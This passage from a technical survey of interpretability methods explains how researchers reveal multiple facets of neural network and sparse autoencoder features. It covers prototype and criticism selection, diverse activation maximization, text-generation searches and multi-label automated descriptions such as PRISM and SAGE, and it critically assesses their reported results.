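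MMD-critic chooses criticisms for which f is far from zero in either direction, and adds a log-determinant term so that they also differ from one another. Two criticisms for the invented feature would be an error-hiding passage and a legal text. The report should include the sign of f, which shows that the prototypes missed the first pattern and slightly overstate the second.

This result is better than that of farthest-first or facility location, but it depends on treating all recipes as equally similar. With a similarity measure that distinguishes soups from cakes, nine recipes would represent some kinds badly. Because recipes are so common, f could exceed 0.01 for those kinds, and recipes could then take the places meant for criticisms.

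Criticisms can also be flukes. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), which published the paper, wrote that the method for choosing criticisms seemed to be a form of outlier selection, and objected that the paper had not compared it with existing forms. In *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024), which uses a different method, criticisms had much higher outlier scores than prototypes on several datasets. That paper counts this as a success, since criticisms are supposed to be unusual. In a feature report, the high scores are another reason to check how many neighbours each criticism has.

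Kim and colleagues tested their method on four people, in a pilot study that Jitkrittum's slides reproduce. For each question, participants saw several groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and chose which group a new image belonged to. Each participant answered 18 scored questions, with four kinds of display.

| Examples shown | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
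| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| A large set of images | 56% | 1.86 |

Criticisms appeared to make people more accurate but slower. With four participants, the 12.5-percentage-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and Kim and colleagues described the study as preliminary. A second NIPS reviewer suggested that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much.

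A later study, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), suggests the opposite. Participants scored 53.2 with MMD-critic's prototypes alone and 50.6 with three prototypes and three criticisms. They scored highest, 57.1, with prototypes and criticisms chosen by how easily small changes to an image made the model misclassify it.

Together, the two studies don't establish that criticisms help readers. Participants also had to classify images, but a safety reviewer needs to notice when a group contains a rare and unrelated kind of example, which neither study tested.

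### Varied selection in recent feature research

Recent work on features often chooses examples by activation strength instead of content. *DECODE* (2026) shows 20 examples for each feature, five from each quarter of its activations. Van der Ben and colleagues drew ten examples at random from the 100 strongest. The first method would usually miss the error-hiding passages, and the second would return only legal text.

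*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* selects excerpts by both content and activation. It keeps 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent by average activation, sorts them into five clusters, and gives a language model the 20 strongest from each. The first step can completely remove a pattern that activates the feature only weakly.

The second step does less harm and can even help. Suppose a researcher kept all of the invented feature's firings, and clustering separated the legal text but left the error-hiding passages with the recipes. Ranking the mixed cluster by strength would then reveal the error-hiding passages, which were hidden while the legal text was in the same list. They would make up about five of the 20 strongest firings, because their mean activation is higher than that of recipes. Twenty random firings from the cluster would usually include none.

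De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested varied selection most directly, in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. They trained a language model to write texts that activate a given direction, and had it write 64 for each of 512 SAE features. A second model wrote a label from 16 of these texts. The researchers chose either the 16 that activated the feature most strongly or a varied 16 picked by farthest-first selection, which compared either the words in the texts or the internal states the texts produced in the network. The second model then used its label to judge which passages from a corpus would activate the feature.

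| Examples behind the label | Accuracy (chance is 50%) | Activating passages recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 16 strongest generated texts | 68.0% | 38% |
| 16 varied by wording | 69.4% | 40% |
| 16 varied by internal state | 69.0% | 40% |
| 16 strongest corpus passages, from different documents | 81.0% | 71% |

Selecting for variety made almost no difference, and the small gains may be noise, because De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not compare the methods feature by feature. They suggest that a feature's 64 generated texts may all show the same facet, in which case no selection from them could reveal another. Passages from the corpus did much better even though the researchers chose them for strength, which fits this explanation. But the researchers judged only one label for each feature, so the results can't show whether someone reading the examples directly would have noticed more patterns.

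## Generating inputs that reveal further patterns

A selection rule can choose only among inputs that someone has collected. Researchers can also generate new inputs by changing an image or a text step by step until a feature fires strongly on it, which can reveal patterns that the corpus lacks. But an ordinary search of this kind tends to find only one pattern, as a list of top examples often does, and the generated input may be unlike anything the network processes in use.

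### Activation maximization

The standard method, activation maximization, keeps the network fixed and adjusts the input. For an image x, the goal is

x* = arg max over x of [a(x) − R(x)],

where a(x) is the feature's activation and R(x) is a regularizer, a penalty on images that look unnatural. The program usually starts from random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the quantity in brackets, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats.

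Optimizing an image without a regularizer produces mostly noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes fine, repetitive patterns that the network responds to strongly but that don't occur in real life. One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also suppresses genuine edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, which discourages patterns that work only in one exact arrangement of pixels. The strongest remedy is to search only among images that a generative model can produce.

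The choice of regularizer affects what the picture shows. A generative model makes the pictures look realistic, but it may be unclear which parts come from the feature and which from the generative model. Cammarata's explanation of the whiskers and fur in the images for unit 4e:55 raises a similar doubt.

### Why one run shows one facet or a blend

The search adjusts its starting image until no small change raises the activation further, so it ends on one peak. According to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016), Erhan and colleagues tried in 2009 to find other peaks by starting again from different noise, but they usually got the same final image.

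A toy model shows how this can happen and why some searches produce a blend instead. Suppose one pattern fills a fraction u of the image and another fills the rest, v = 1 − u. Whether a search produces a blend depends on how the feature combines the two patterns.

| Activation | One pattern fills the image | Half of each | What the search returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| √u + √v (extra amounts of a pattern add less and less) | 1 | 1.41 | A blend |
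| u + v − 2uv (each pattern suppresses the other) | 1 | 0.5 | The pattern that the start already favours |

Suppose the patterns suppress each other but the second is twice as effective, so that the activation is u + 2v − 2uv. Every start with v above one quarter climbs to the second pattern. Different noise images probably produce similar activations inside the network, so they would tend to start on the same side of that threshold and end at the same peak.

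Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, also suspect that mutual suppression determines whether a search produces several facets at once or only one. They consider both results inadequate.

Nguyen and colleagues tested starting points between two facets by mixing a photograph of large ostrich heads against a blue sky with one of distant ostriches on a grassy plain, in various proportions. Searches from these mixtures produced one scene or the other, not a hybrid. Searches from an image of a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced a whole pepper. The researchers suggest that the search may reach whole peppers from a wider range of starting points because they are more common, or that the network never learned to associate stuffing with peppers. A facet missing from the generated images may therefore be absent from the feature or just hard to reach.

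A blended image is just as ambiguous, because it can't show on its own whether a neuron is multifaceted or polysemantic. The image generated for one neuron in a late layer looked like a turtle combined with a scuba diver. The 15 real images that activated the neuron most included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it may represent "something underwater".

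### Multifaceted feature visualization

Nguyen and colleagues addressed this by starting each search near a different facet. They used an eight-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. For an output neuron, such as the one for bell peppers, the method has seven steps.

1. Take all the training images of the class, about 1,300.
2. Run each through the network and record the 4,096 activations in the second-to-last layer. This list of numbers is the image's code.
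3. Shorten each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most.
4. Place the codes on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
5. Divide the points on the plane into ten clusters with k-means.
6. In each cluster, average the 15 images nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
7. Run activation maximization from each of the ten blurred averages.

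The results included red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. The grocery-store neuron's images included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the shop front seen from the car park. The bow-tie neuron's images included cats wearing bow ties.

For a neuron in a hidden layer, the method instead starts from the 1,000 images that activate it most strongly, out of a separate set of 50,000. It takes the codes from the neuron's own layer. As with PRISM, keeping only the top images can remove weak facets before clustering begins.

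The method also averages within clusters, so it can lose a facet that shares a cluster with a more common one. In an image version of the invented feature, if the error-hiding facet ended up in a recipe cluster, the 15 images nearest the centre would probably all show recipes. Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging 15 images worked better than averaging 1, 50, 100 or 200. They aren't sure why averages help. An average may provide a general layout and colour scheme, or it may leave faint copies of its 15 images for the search to recover.

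Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters by hand, so the method returns ten images however many facets the neuron has. If there are 12 facets, at least two will have no image of their own, and if there are three, several images will show the same facet. They say that finding the true number automatically remains an open problem. The searches can also drift far from their starting points. In one case, searches that started from a white photocopier and a truck both ended with what looked like a yellow dog. A penalty for moving too far from the starting code did not help in preliminary tests.

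### A term that rewards difference

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say the clustering method had "limited success" and propose a simpler one. They generate several images at once and add a diversity term to the objective to make the images differ from one another.

The term compares images by their Gram matrices, a tool from software that copies artistic styles. Take a layer of the network and let hᵢ(x, y) be the response of its filter i at position (x, y). The Gram matrix of an image has the entries

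Gᵢⱼ = Σ over x, y of hᵢ(x, y) · hⱼ(x, y).

An entry is large if filters i and j respond strongly at the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which textures and shapes the image contains but not where they are. The diversity term is

C = − Σₐ Σ_{b ≠ a} (vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b)) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖),

where a and b run over the images and vec writes a matrix out as one long list. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two images, which is 1 when their lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. The search maximises C together with the activations, so it favours images that activate the feature in different ways.

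For unit 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, ordinary activation maximization produced eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges. The common element was the texture of fur. Real images broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. For a unit in a later layer, the diversity term revealed several kinds of ball.

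*Feature Visualization* also notes that pushing the generated images to differ can introduce unrelated artefacts, such as eyes, and can make the images differ in unnatural ways. In the ball example, the images did not clearly separate footballs from golf and tennis balls, though a reader might want them to. An eye in one of several generated images is therefore weak evidence that a feature responds to eyes. A researcher can test this by removing the eye and checking whether the activation falls.

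### Facet probes

Goh and colleagues instead let the researcher choose which facet to look for. They studied CLIP, the model of images and text that several clustering methods use to produce embeddings. Its neurons can respond to photographs, drawings and written words about the same subject. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, they checked 50 neurons in a late layer and classed 76 percent as interpretable, 18 percent as polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6 percent as not yet interpretable.

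The researcher first collects images on a theme, such as faces or indoor scenes, and trains a linear probe to distinguish them from ordinary images. The probe is a list of weights w, one for each activation in an earlier layer. Let g(x) be the activations in that layer and f the rest of the calculation that leads to the feature. The search then maximises

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

The first term is the feature's activation. In the second, ∇f is how fast the feature's activation changes with each earlier unit, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The product, activation times derivative, is the same score that PURE uses to cluster inputs. The second term therefore rewards images that activate the feature through units associated with the theme.

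A simpler objective would add wᵀg(x), which rewards anything related to the theme. With a face probe, optimizing it could put a face in a corner of the image even if the face didn't affect the feature. Goh and colleagues found that their version gave much better images, probably because the derivative reduces the influence of units that don't affect the feature. Comparing images by the same product also "dramatically" improved the diversity term.

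The themes for CLIP included text, faces, logos, architecture, indoor scenes, nature and poses. A search with a probe can find a facet that ordinary activation maximization would miss because another facet is stronger. However, someone still has to think of the theme, and the search will produce an image even if the feature has no such facet. A researcher should therefore check that the first term is high on its own, apart from the second, and run the same probe on other features for comparison.

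### Varied images with high activation

If the pressure to differ is too weak, the images are all alike, and if it is too strong, some of them barely activate the feature. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, set a rule for choosing between these extremes. They generate n images together and maximise

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min over i ≠ j of d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

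Here P(xᵢ) is the probability of an image under a model of natural images, and d is the distance between two images' activations in the preceding layer. They try a range of values for λ and use the largest that keeps the average activation above a fixed fraction of the maximum, which was 90 percent for the image networks they studied.

The last term uses the smallest distance between any two images because a high average doesn't guarantee coverage. Suppose a feature responds equally to stripes at every phase, meaning every sideways shift of the pattern. The phases form a circle, on which six images could be placed three at 0° and three at 180°, or evenly at 60° intervals. The average angle between pairs is 108° in both cases, so a high average can hide large gaps. The smallest angle is 0° in the first case and 60° in the second. Cadena and colleagues argue that the average would be higher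 for the two bunched groups, but the arrangements tie when distance is measured by angle.

They first tested the method on a model of a complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of one orientation at any phase. The model responded slightly more strongly at one phase than at the others. Without the last term, four of six searches found that phase. With a suitable λ, the six images were spread around the circle of phases. A scientist who saw only the images found without that term could have mistaken the complex cell for a simple cell, which responds to one phase.

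In one layer of the image network VGG-19, the smallest distance between images could at least double while the average activation stayed at or above 90 percent of its maximum. Units in a copy of the network with random weights allowed much less variation, so most of this tolerance came from training. The results also show that random restarts understate how varied a feature's inputs can be, even in fairly early layers.

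The threshold determines which facets can appear. The invented feature's strongest activations are about 11.8 for legal text, 8.4 for recipes and 8.2 for error-hiding passages. If generated texts can't exceed these values, a set of four legal texts, one recipe and one error-hiding passage could average about 10.6, just over 90 percent of the maximum. But if every text had to reach 85 percent of the maximum, about 10, only legal text would qualify.

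### Tests on mice and monkeys

Neuroscientists face the same problem with biological neurons, and they have shown generated images to animals to test predictions. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day test. On the first day, the researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's responses and used them to generate a single best image and 20 varied ones for each selected neuron. The networks predicted that each varied image would produce at least 85 percent of the response to the best image. On the second day, the researchers showed the generated images to the same mice.

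Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 percent of the response to the best image, which is below the prediction but still strong. Random changes of the same size to the best image and natural image patches equally close to it, pixel by pixel, produced much weaker responses. The method had therefore found particular kinds of variation that the neurons tolerate.

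The results for individual images are less certain. In a test with 20 repetitions per image, 274 of 1,490 varied images fell significantly short of the 85 percent level. Some of the others may have fallen short too, because the test had limited power to detect a shortfall. Ding and colleagues estimate that individual images typically reached 64 to 73 percent. They also chose neurons whose generated images were unusually varied, so the averages may not hold for the visual cortex as a whole.

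Many neurons responded to a fixed pattern in one part of their visual field and to any section of a certain texture in another. A single best image could not have revealed this. To find out whether images like the generated ones occur naturally, Ding and colleagues ran 41 million crops of real photographs through their networks. Only 0.006 percent reached the 85 percent level, and only 37 percent of neurons had more than 20 such crops. Those crops closely resembled the generated images but were less varied. At that rate, a search of 10,000 crops would find fewer than one on average, so failing to find a generated pattern in a small collection of real images is weak evidence that it doesn't occur naturally.

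Cadena and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicts the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, but did not show the generated images to monkeys. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, used similar networks to generate the images that most raised and most lowered a neuron's predicted activity, and separately ranked 1.2 million real images. Many neurons had one visual feature that increased their firing and a different one that suppressed it below its resting rate. Activation maximization can show only the feature that increases firing. Researchers can also search for inputs that minimize an artificial neuron's value, provided they use the value before any step that sets negative values to zero.

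### Searching for text

Text is harder to generate in this way because it consists of separate tokens, which can't change gradually like the colour of a pixel. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, build on a method called Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). It uses derivatives to estimate which replacement tokens would raise a feature's activation, tries several, and keeps the best. For a text t with n tokens, it looks for high values of

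a(t) + (λ / n) Σ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i. A larger λ makes the text more fluent but usually lowers its activation.

A search that replaces one token at a time can get stuck when only changing several at once would help. Graham and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the candidate texts every 50 rounds. Every 15 rounds, the other method keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, plus some random ones, and a second language model fills in the rest.

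Tests of these methods covered 205 SAE features from Gemma and Llama language models. For 97 percent of the features, the second method produced a reasonably fluent text with a higher activation than the strongest corpus example. GPT-4o working alone, given the feature's label and top examples, did so for 17 percent.

Some of the generated texts also corrected or widened a label. One feature's top examples were mostly about recent celebrities, but the search found stronger activations with famous people of the past. The feature may still represent a single concept, famous people, so generation can broaden a facet without finding an unrelated one. For another feature, GPT-4o had followed a misleading label and done poorly, and the generated texts showed that the feature fires mostly on the number "1".

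The EPO objective does not reward texts for differing from one another in meaning. For the invented feature, an EPO search would probably return legal text. Even if the search started from an error-hiding passage, replacements that introduced legal phrasing could raise the activation and gradually turn the passage into a contract. A researcher could instead start one search from each cluster of real firings and keep the intermediate texts as well as the final one.

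Graham and colleagues found that the search often gets stuck, even with random restarts. Generic or repetitive sentences can also get high fluency scores under their method. The search was much less successful at recovering planted triggers than at activating features.

### Generated images for sparse autoencoder features

An SAE can make generated images clearer by separating patterns before the search begins. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared SAE features with raw channels (the layer's original units) in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They started each search from an image made by amplifying the feature inside the model, and without this starting image the searches produced noise.

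The images generated for one raw channel mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. Those generated for the SAE features showed recognisable subjects such as roses, cables and human figures. For one SAE feature, the real images with high activations had no common object or texture, but the generated images consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The real images were composed along the same diagonal, which was hard to notice before seeing the generated ones.

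Both kinds of feature activated far above their usual range. The raw channel reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, and the diagonal SAE feature reached 10.6, against a normal maximum of 3 to 4. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the search on the raw channel found adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks of the network, but they treat the SAE feature's high activation as a sign of success. The activation values alone don't justify treating the two results differently. The better evidence is that the images generated for the SAE feature match real ones.

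The strength of the regularizer also affected what the generated images showed. One SAE feature produced a muddy, crowd-like texture under weak regularization, but stronger regularization produced cables, which also appear in the feature's real images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all the images by eye, and they caution that individual SAE features may still be multifaceted.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to split a polysemantic channel into several channels that each respond to one concept, so that activation maximization can produce a separate image for each. *VITAL* (2025) presents separate images for the concepts in polysemantic neurons alongside the images from an earlier method. Separate images are easier to read than a blend, but a concept that the split misses will have no image.

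Ferrando and colleagues used steering to label features from a blank image, which requires no search. They tested each label by generating images from it and calculating how often such an image activated the feature more than a random real image did. For Gemma 3, labels from steering alone scored 0.675, where 0.5 is chance. Labels from the top images scored 0.723 or 0.791, depending on how the images marked the active regions, and combining the two methods scored 0.788 or 0.838. Labels from the top images also tended to score better when steering had independently produced a similar label. But a single description from steering, like a single generated image, can omit a facet of the feature.

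### Checking a generated pattern against real inputs

Generated inputs are useful mainly because they help separate what activates a feature from what merely tends to appear nearby. For a feature that detects branches, a search should add a bird only if the bird raises the activation or the regularizer favours it. Generation can also produce combinations that the corpus lacks. However, it doesn't show what share of the feature's activations each pattern accounts for, and an input that activates the feature strongly may never occur in use.

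A researcher can check a generated pattern on real inputs that were not used to produce it. This matters especially for multifaceted feature visualization, because it starts from averages of real images, and the images it generates may resemble real ones partly for that reason.

Suppose a search on the invented feature produces a text about an employee who conceals a mistake. The researcher first writes down the proposed pattern, "passages about hiding an error from a supervisor", then collects, say, 50 real passages that fit it and 50 similar ones that don't, such as ones about employees who report their mistakes. The researcher must choose both sets by content, without looking at activations. If the feature fires on ten of the first set and none of the second, chance is an unlikely explanation, because all ten would fall in the first set less than once in a thousand times if firing were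 unrelated to the pattern.

The comparison passages should be real as well. In Ferrando and colleagues' test, the images that fit the label are generated and the others are real photographs, so a feature that responds to an artefact of generated images could score well even if its label is wrong.

If the feature fires on none of the 50 fitting passages, its firing rate on such passages is below about 6 percent by the rule of three. That would be strong evidence against the proposed description, but the feature might still respond to something narrower in the generated text, such as one phrase. The researcher can delete or replace parts of the text to find out what the activation depends on, then write a new description and test it on fresh passages.

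Passing the test shows that the pattern activates the feature in real text, but not what share of the feature's firings it accounts for. To estimate that share, the researcher has to return to a random sample of firings and count. To see where the pattern lies in the activation range, the researcher can follow Goh and colleagues' study of a CLIP neuron for Donald Trump. They collected about 650 images across the whole range, and people sorted them into categories without knowing the activations. More than 90 percent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while associates such as Mike Pence produced weaker responses.

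When no real examples are available, the researcher can write passages or take photographs that fit the pattern, which at least removes the quirks of the search. A pattern that activates the feature only in generated inputs can still go in the report, labelled as generated and with its share given as unknown.

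## Describing several patterns in words

Since 2023, researchers have usually used a language model to describe the patterns they find for a feature. The standard output is one short label per feature. Newer methods produce several labels, which can reveal patterns that a single label misses, but the published scores for these methods are easy to misread.

### One label per feature

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work follows. GPT-4 read excerpts that strongly activated a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and wrote a short explanation. A model given only this explanation then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

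In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, and only just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons might be too polysemantic for a short explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later tested whether the neurons fired on all the text that fitted their explanations and on nothing else. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

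The procedure has changed less than the models that carry it out. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a typical pipeline now samples documents from across a feature's activation range and prompts a model for a description of 10 to 20 tokens. The wider sample can contain more patterns, but the description is still short, so a model given two unrelated patterns has to leave one out or use a phrase vague enough to cover both.

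For the invented feature, the strongest examples lead to the label "legal boilerplate", but a mixture of recipes and contracts might lead to "formal or instructional writing". If such writing makes up 20 percent of the corpus, the feature would fire on at most one in 20 of the tokens the label covers, because it fires on only 1 percent of all tokens. The label would still leave out the error-hiding passages.

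A vague label doesn't always mean that a feature responds to several patterns. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it responds to a much narrower pattern, code in the Dart programming language.

Labels can also be too broad in ways that are hard to notice in English. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested features whose labels describe a meaning rather than a word. These features missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English.

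### Five labels per feature

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives each feature five descriptions instead of one. It ranks 512-token excerpts by the feature's average activation over all their tokens, takes 1,000 from the top 1 percent, and groups them into five clusters. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the strongest excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short description of what they share.

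One neuron in GPT-2 XL was on an earlier list of neurons that might be monosemantic, meaning that they respond to a single concept. But PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

Ranking excerpts by their average activation favours patterns that fire on many tokens in the same excerpt. If the invented feature fired at an activation of 8 on 100 tokens of a contract, the excerpt's average would be about 1.6. An excerpt with a single error-hiding token at an activation of 5 would average about 0.01. The selected excerpts could easily all be legal text, and the five labels might then be leases, software licences, privacy policies, warranties and court filings.

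The instructions can also make labels vaguer, because they tell the model not to list the highlighted words and to "try to find overarching concepts instead". Clustering reduces this risk, since each label has to cover only one cluster, but a cluster that mixes two patterns can still get a single vague label.

To measure how varied the labels are, PRISM embeds them and averages the cosine similarity over all ten pairs:

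P = (1/10) Σ over i < j of cos(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the embedding of label i. A low value is supposed to indicate a polysemantic feature.

This average can hide a single unrelated label. Suppose that four labels describe kinds of legal text, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and a fifth describes hiding an error, with a similarity of 0.3 to the rest. Six pairs score 0.9 and four score 0.3, so P is 0.66. P would also be 0.66 for five loosely related labels with a similarity of 0.66 between every pair. Reporting the lowest similarity as well would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.3 in the first and 0.66 in the second.

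Labelling one feature took about nine minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. At that rate, labelling all 131,000 units of an SAE would take more than two years on one processor, so the method suits features that a researcher already has a reason to examine.

### What the best of five labels shows

To test a label, PRISM has Gemini write ten texts that fit it and compares them with 1,000 control texts. The main score, AUC, is the probability that the feature's average activation over tokens is higher on a random one of the ten texts than on a random control text. A perfect label scores 1 and a useless one should score about 0.5.

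The benchmark covered about 60 features from each of four models. For GPT-2 XL, the single labels came from Bills and colleagues' method. For the other models, they came from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, which also uses how features affect the model's output. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Features | Best of PRISM's five labels | Mean of the five | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
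| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) | 0.64 (0.56–0.73) |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) | 0.52 (0.48–0.55) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) |
| GPT-2 Small SAE units | 0.57 (0.53–0.61) | 0.51 (0.50–0.53) | 0.57 (0.53–0.62) |
| Gemma Scope SAE units | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) | 0.43 (0.39–0.46) | 0.58 (0.49–0.67) |

The paper emphasises PRISM's best label, which scores far above the other method's single label on GPT-2 XL. But PRISM gets five attempts in this comparison, and the other method gets one. PRISM's average label scores about as well as the single label on GPT-2 XL and worse on the other three sets of features.

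Some of the best label's advantage is luck. With only ten texts per label, the AUC of a useless label varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five useless labels would score about 0.61 on average. PRISM's sanity checks on GPT-2 XL show a slightly larger effect.

| Source of the five labels | Best of five | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own clusters | 0.85 | 0.65 |
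| Clusters of randomly chosen sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Labels borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best of five labels taken from other neurons scored 0.65, about the same as a single label written for the neuron itself. A fair test would use Bills and colleagues' method to write five labels for each neuron and keep the best of those too.

The sanity checks still give evidence for PRISM on GPT-2 XL. Its best labels score well above the best borrowed ones, so at least one of a neuron's five labels usually describes something that activates it. The other four also contain some information. The best label scores 0.85 and the mean is 0.65, so the other four average 0.60, compared with about 0.49 for the rest of the borrowed labels.

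However, a best-of-five score can't show that a feature has several patterns. A neuron with one pattern and only one correct label out of five could score as well as a neuron with five patterns and five correct labels. The score also doesn't help readers of a report, who see all five labels and don't know which is best. Each label needs to pass a test on its own to support a claim about several patterns.

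The results for SAE units are harder to interpret. On Gemma Scope, even the best of five labels scored lower than the single label, but the intervals overlap and both include 0.5. The mean of 0.43 looks worse than chance, but the scoring may be the cause. The published formula counts a tie as a failure, and SAE units are exactly zero on most text, so a useless label could score far below 0.5. PRISM concludes that neurons give more reliable interpretations than SAE units, but ties could explain part of that difference.

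Incorrect labels also make the similarity score less reliable. On Llama, the five labels for a neuron were about as dissimilar as labels picked at random. The paper suggests that Llama's features are more varied, but the mean AUC was only 0.52, so many of the labels may be wrong, and five unrelated wrong labels would also look like polysemanticity. A researcher should discard labels that fail their own tests before comparing the rest.

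In a further test on GPT-2 XL, excerpts from the top quarter of averages gave the same AUC as excerpts from the top 1 percent, 0.85 for the best label and 0.65 for the mean. The mean for the lower three quarters was 0.53 to 0.56, close to the results for random labels. Researchers can therefore probably include some weaker patterns without making the labels worse, but using excerpts with much lower averages will produce many labels that don't work.

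The only human check covered just six features. One of the paper's co-authors labelled each feature's clusters without seeing PRISM's labels, then rated how polysemantic the feature seemed. For one feature, the co-author's and Gemini's labels both included special occasions and US presidents, but only the co-author's included encryption and only Gemini's included personal experiences. The paper reports a high correlation between the ratings and the similarity scores, but with six features, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

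### Testing and revising labels

Liu and colleagues' NeuronScope, which splits a broad explanation into single conditions and clusters them, also revises its labels over up to five rounds. In each round, a language model reads the earlier versions of a label with their scores and writes eight new candidates. A second model predicts the neuron's activations from each candidate, and NeuronScope keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

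| Model | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

The ranges cover four layers of each model, with 200 of the most frequently active neurons in each layer. Revision raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. But both columns show versions of NeuronScope that write several labels, so the gain is evidence for revising labels and not for having more of them. Liu and colleagues use only selected examples to compare their method with an existing single-label method.

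In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a test text, runs the text through the network and uses the feature's activation to accept, reject or revise the explanation. The feature counts as polysemantic if several explanations that don't overlap survive.

In tests on 120 SAE features, text written from SAGE's labels activated the features more often than text written from Neuronpedia's labels in all 12 layers studied. The largest gap was 67 percent versus 12 percent. SAGE's labels were only modestly better at predicting activations on existing text, and in one layer the two methods tied.

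Many of the improvements in the paper's examples come from narrowing a label. One feature labelled as English contractions with "n't" responded to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't". Testing labels on new text is a good way to find such mistakes, but it doesn't catch patterns that the label omits. The label "legal boilerplate" would pass every test for the invented feature because legal text does activate it.

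*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) gives an explicit rule for deciding when a feature needs more than one label. The paper's system, InterpAgent, keeps several competing hypotheses about what activates the feature and tests each on 12 texts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that should not. It ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, such as the difference in activation between the two groups. One hypothesis dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The system flags a feature as polysemantic if two hypotheses differ in meaning, both have enough support, and neither dominates the other.

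One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology. All four revised labels instead described informal French phrasing, and the system classed the feature as having one meaning. For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" stayed close in the rankings, so the system flagged the feature as polysemantic.

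The requirement that neither hypothesis dominates excludes few pairs. If two hypotheses were equally good and the seven measures were independent, one would dominate the other in only 1 of 64 comparisons. The measures are related, so the true figure is higher, but the thresholds for support and difference in meaning still account for most exclusions. Two poor descriptions of one pattern could also rank close together. A more direct check would be to test whether the feature fires on code with no medical content and on medical text with no code.

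Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also report how often a revised label ranked above the original. The result depended on the language model that wrote the labels.

| Model writing the labels | Features | Revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

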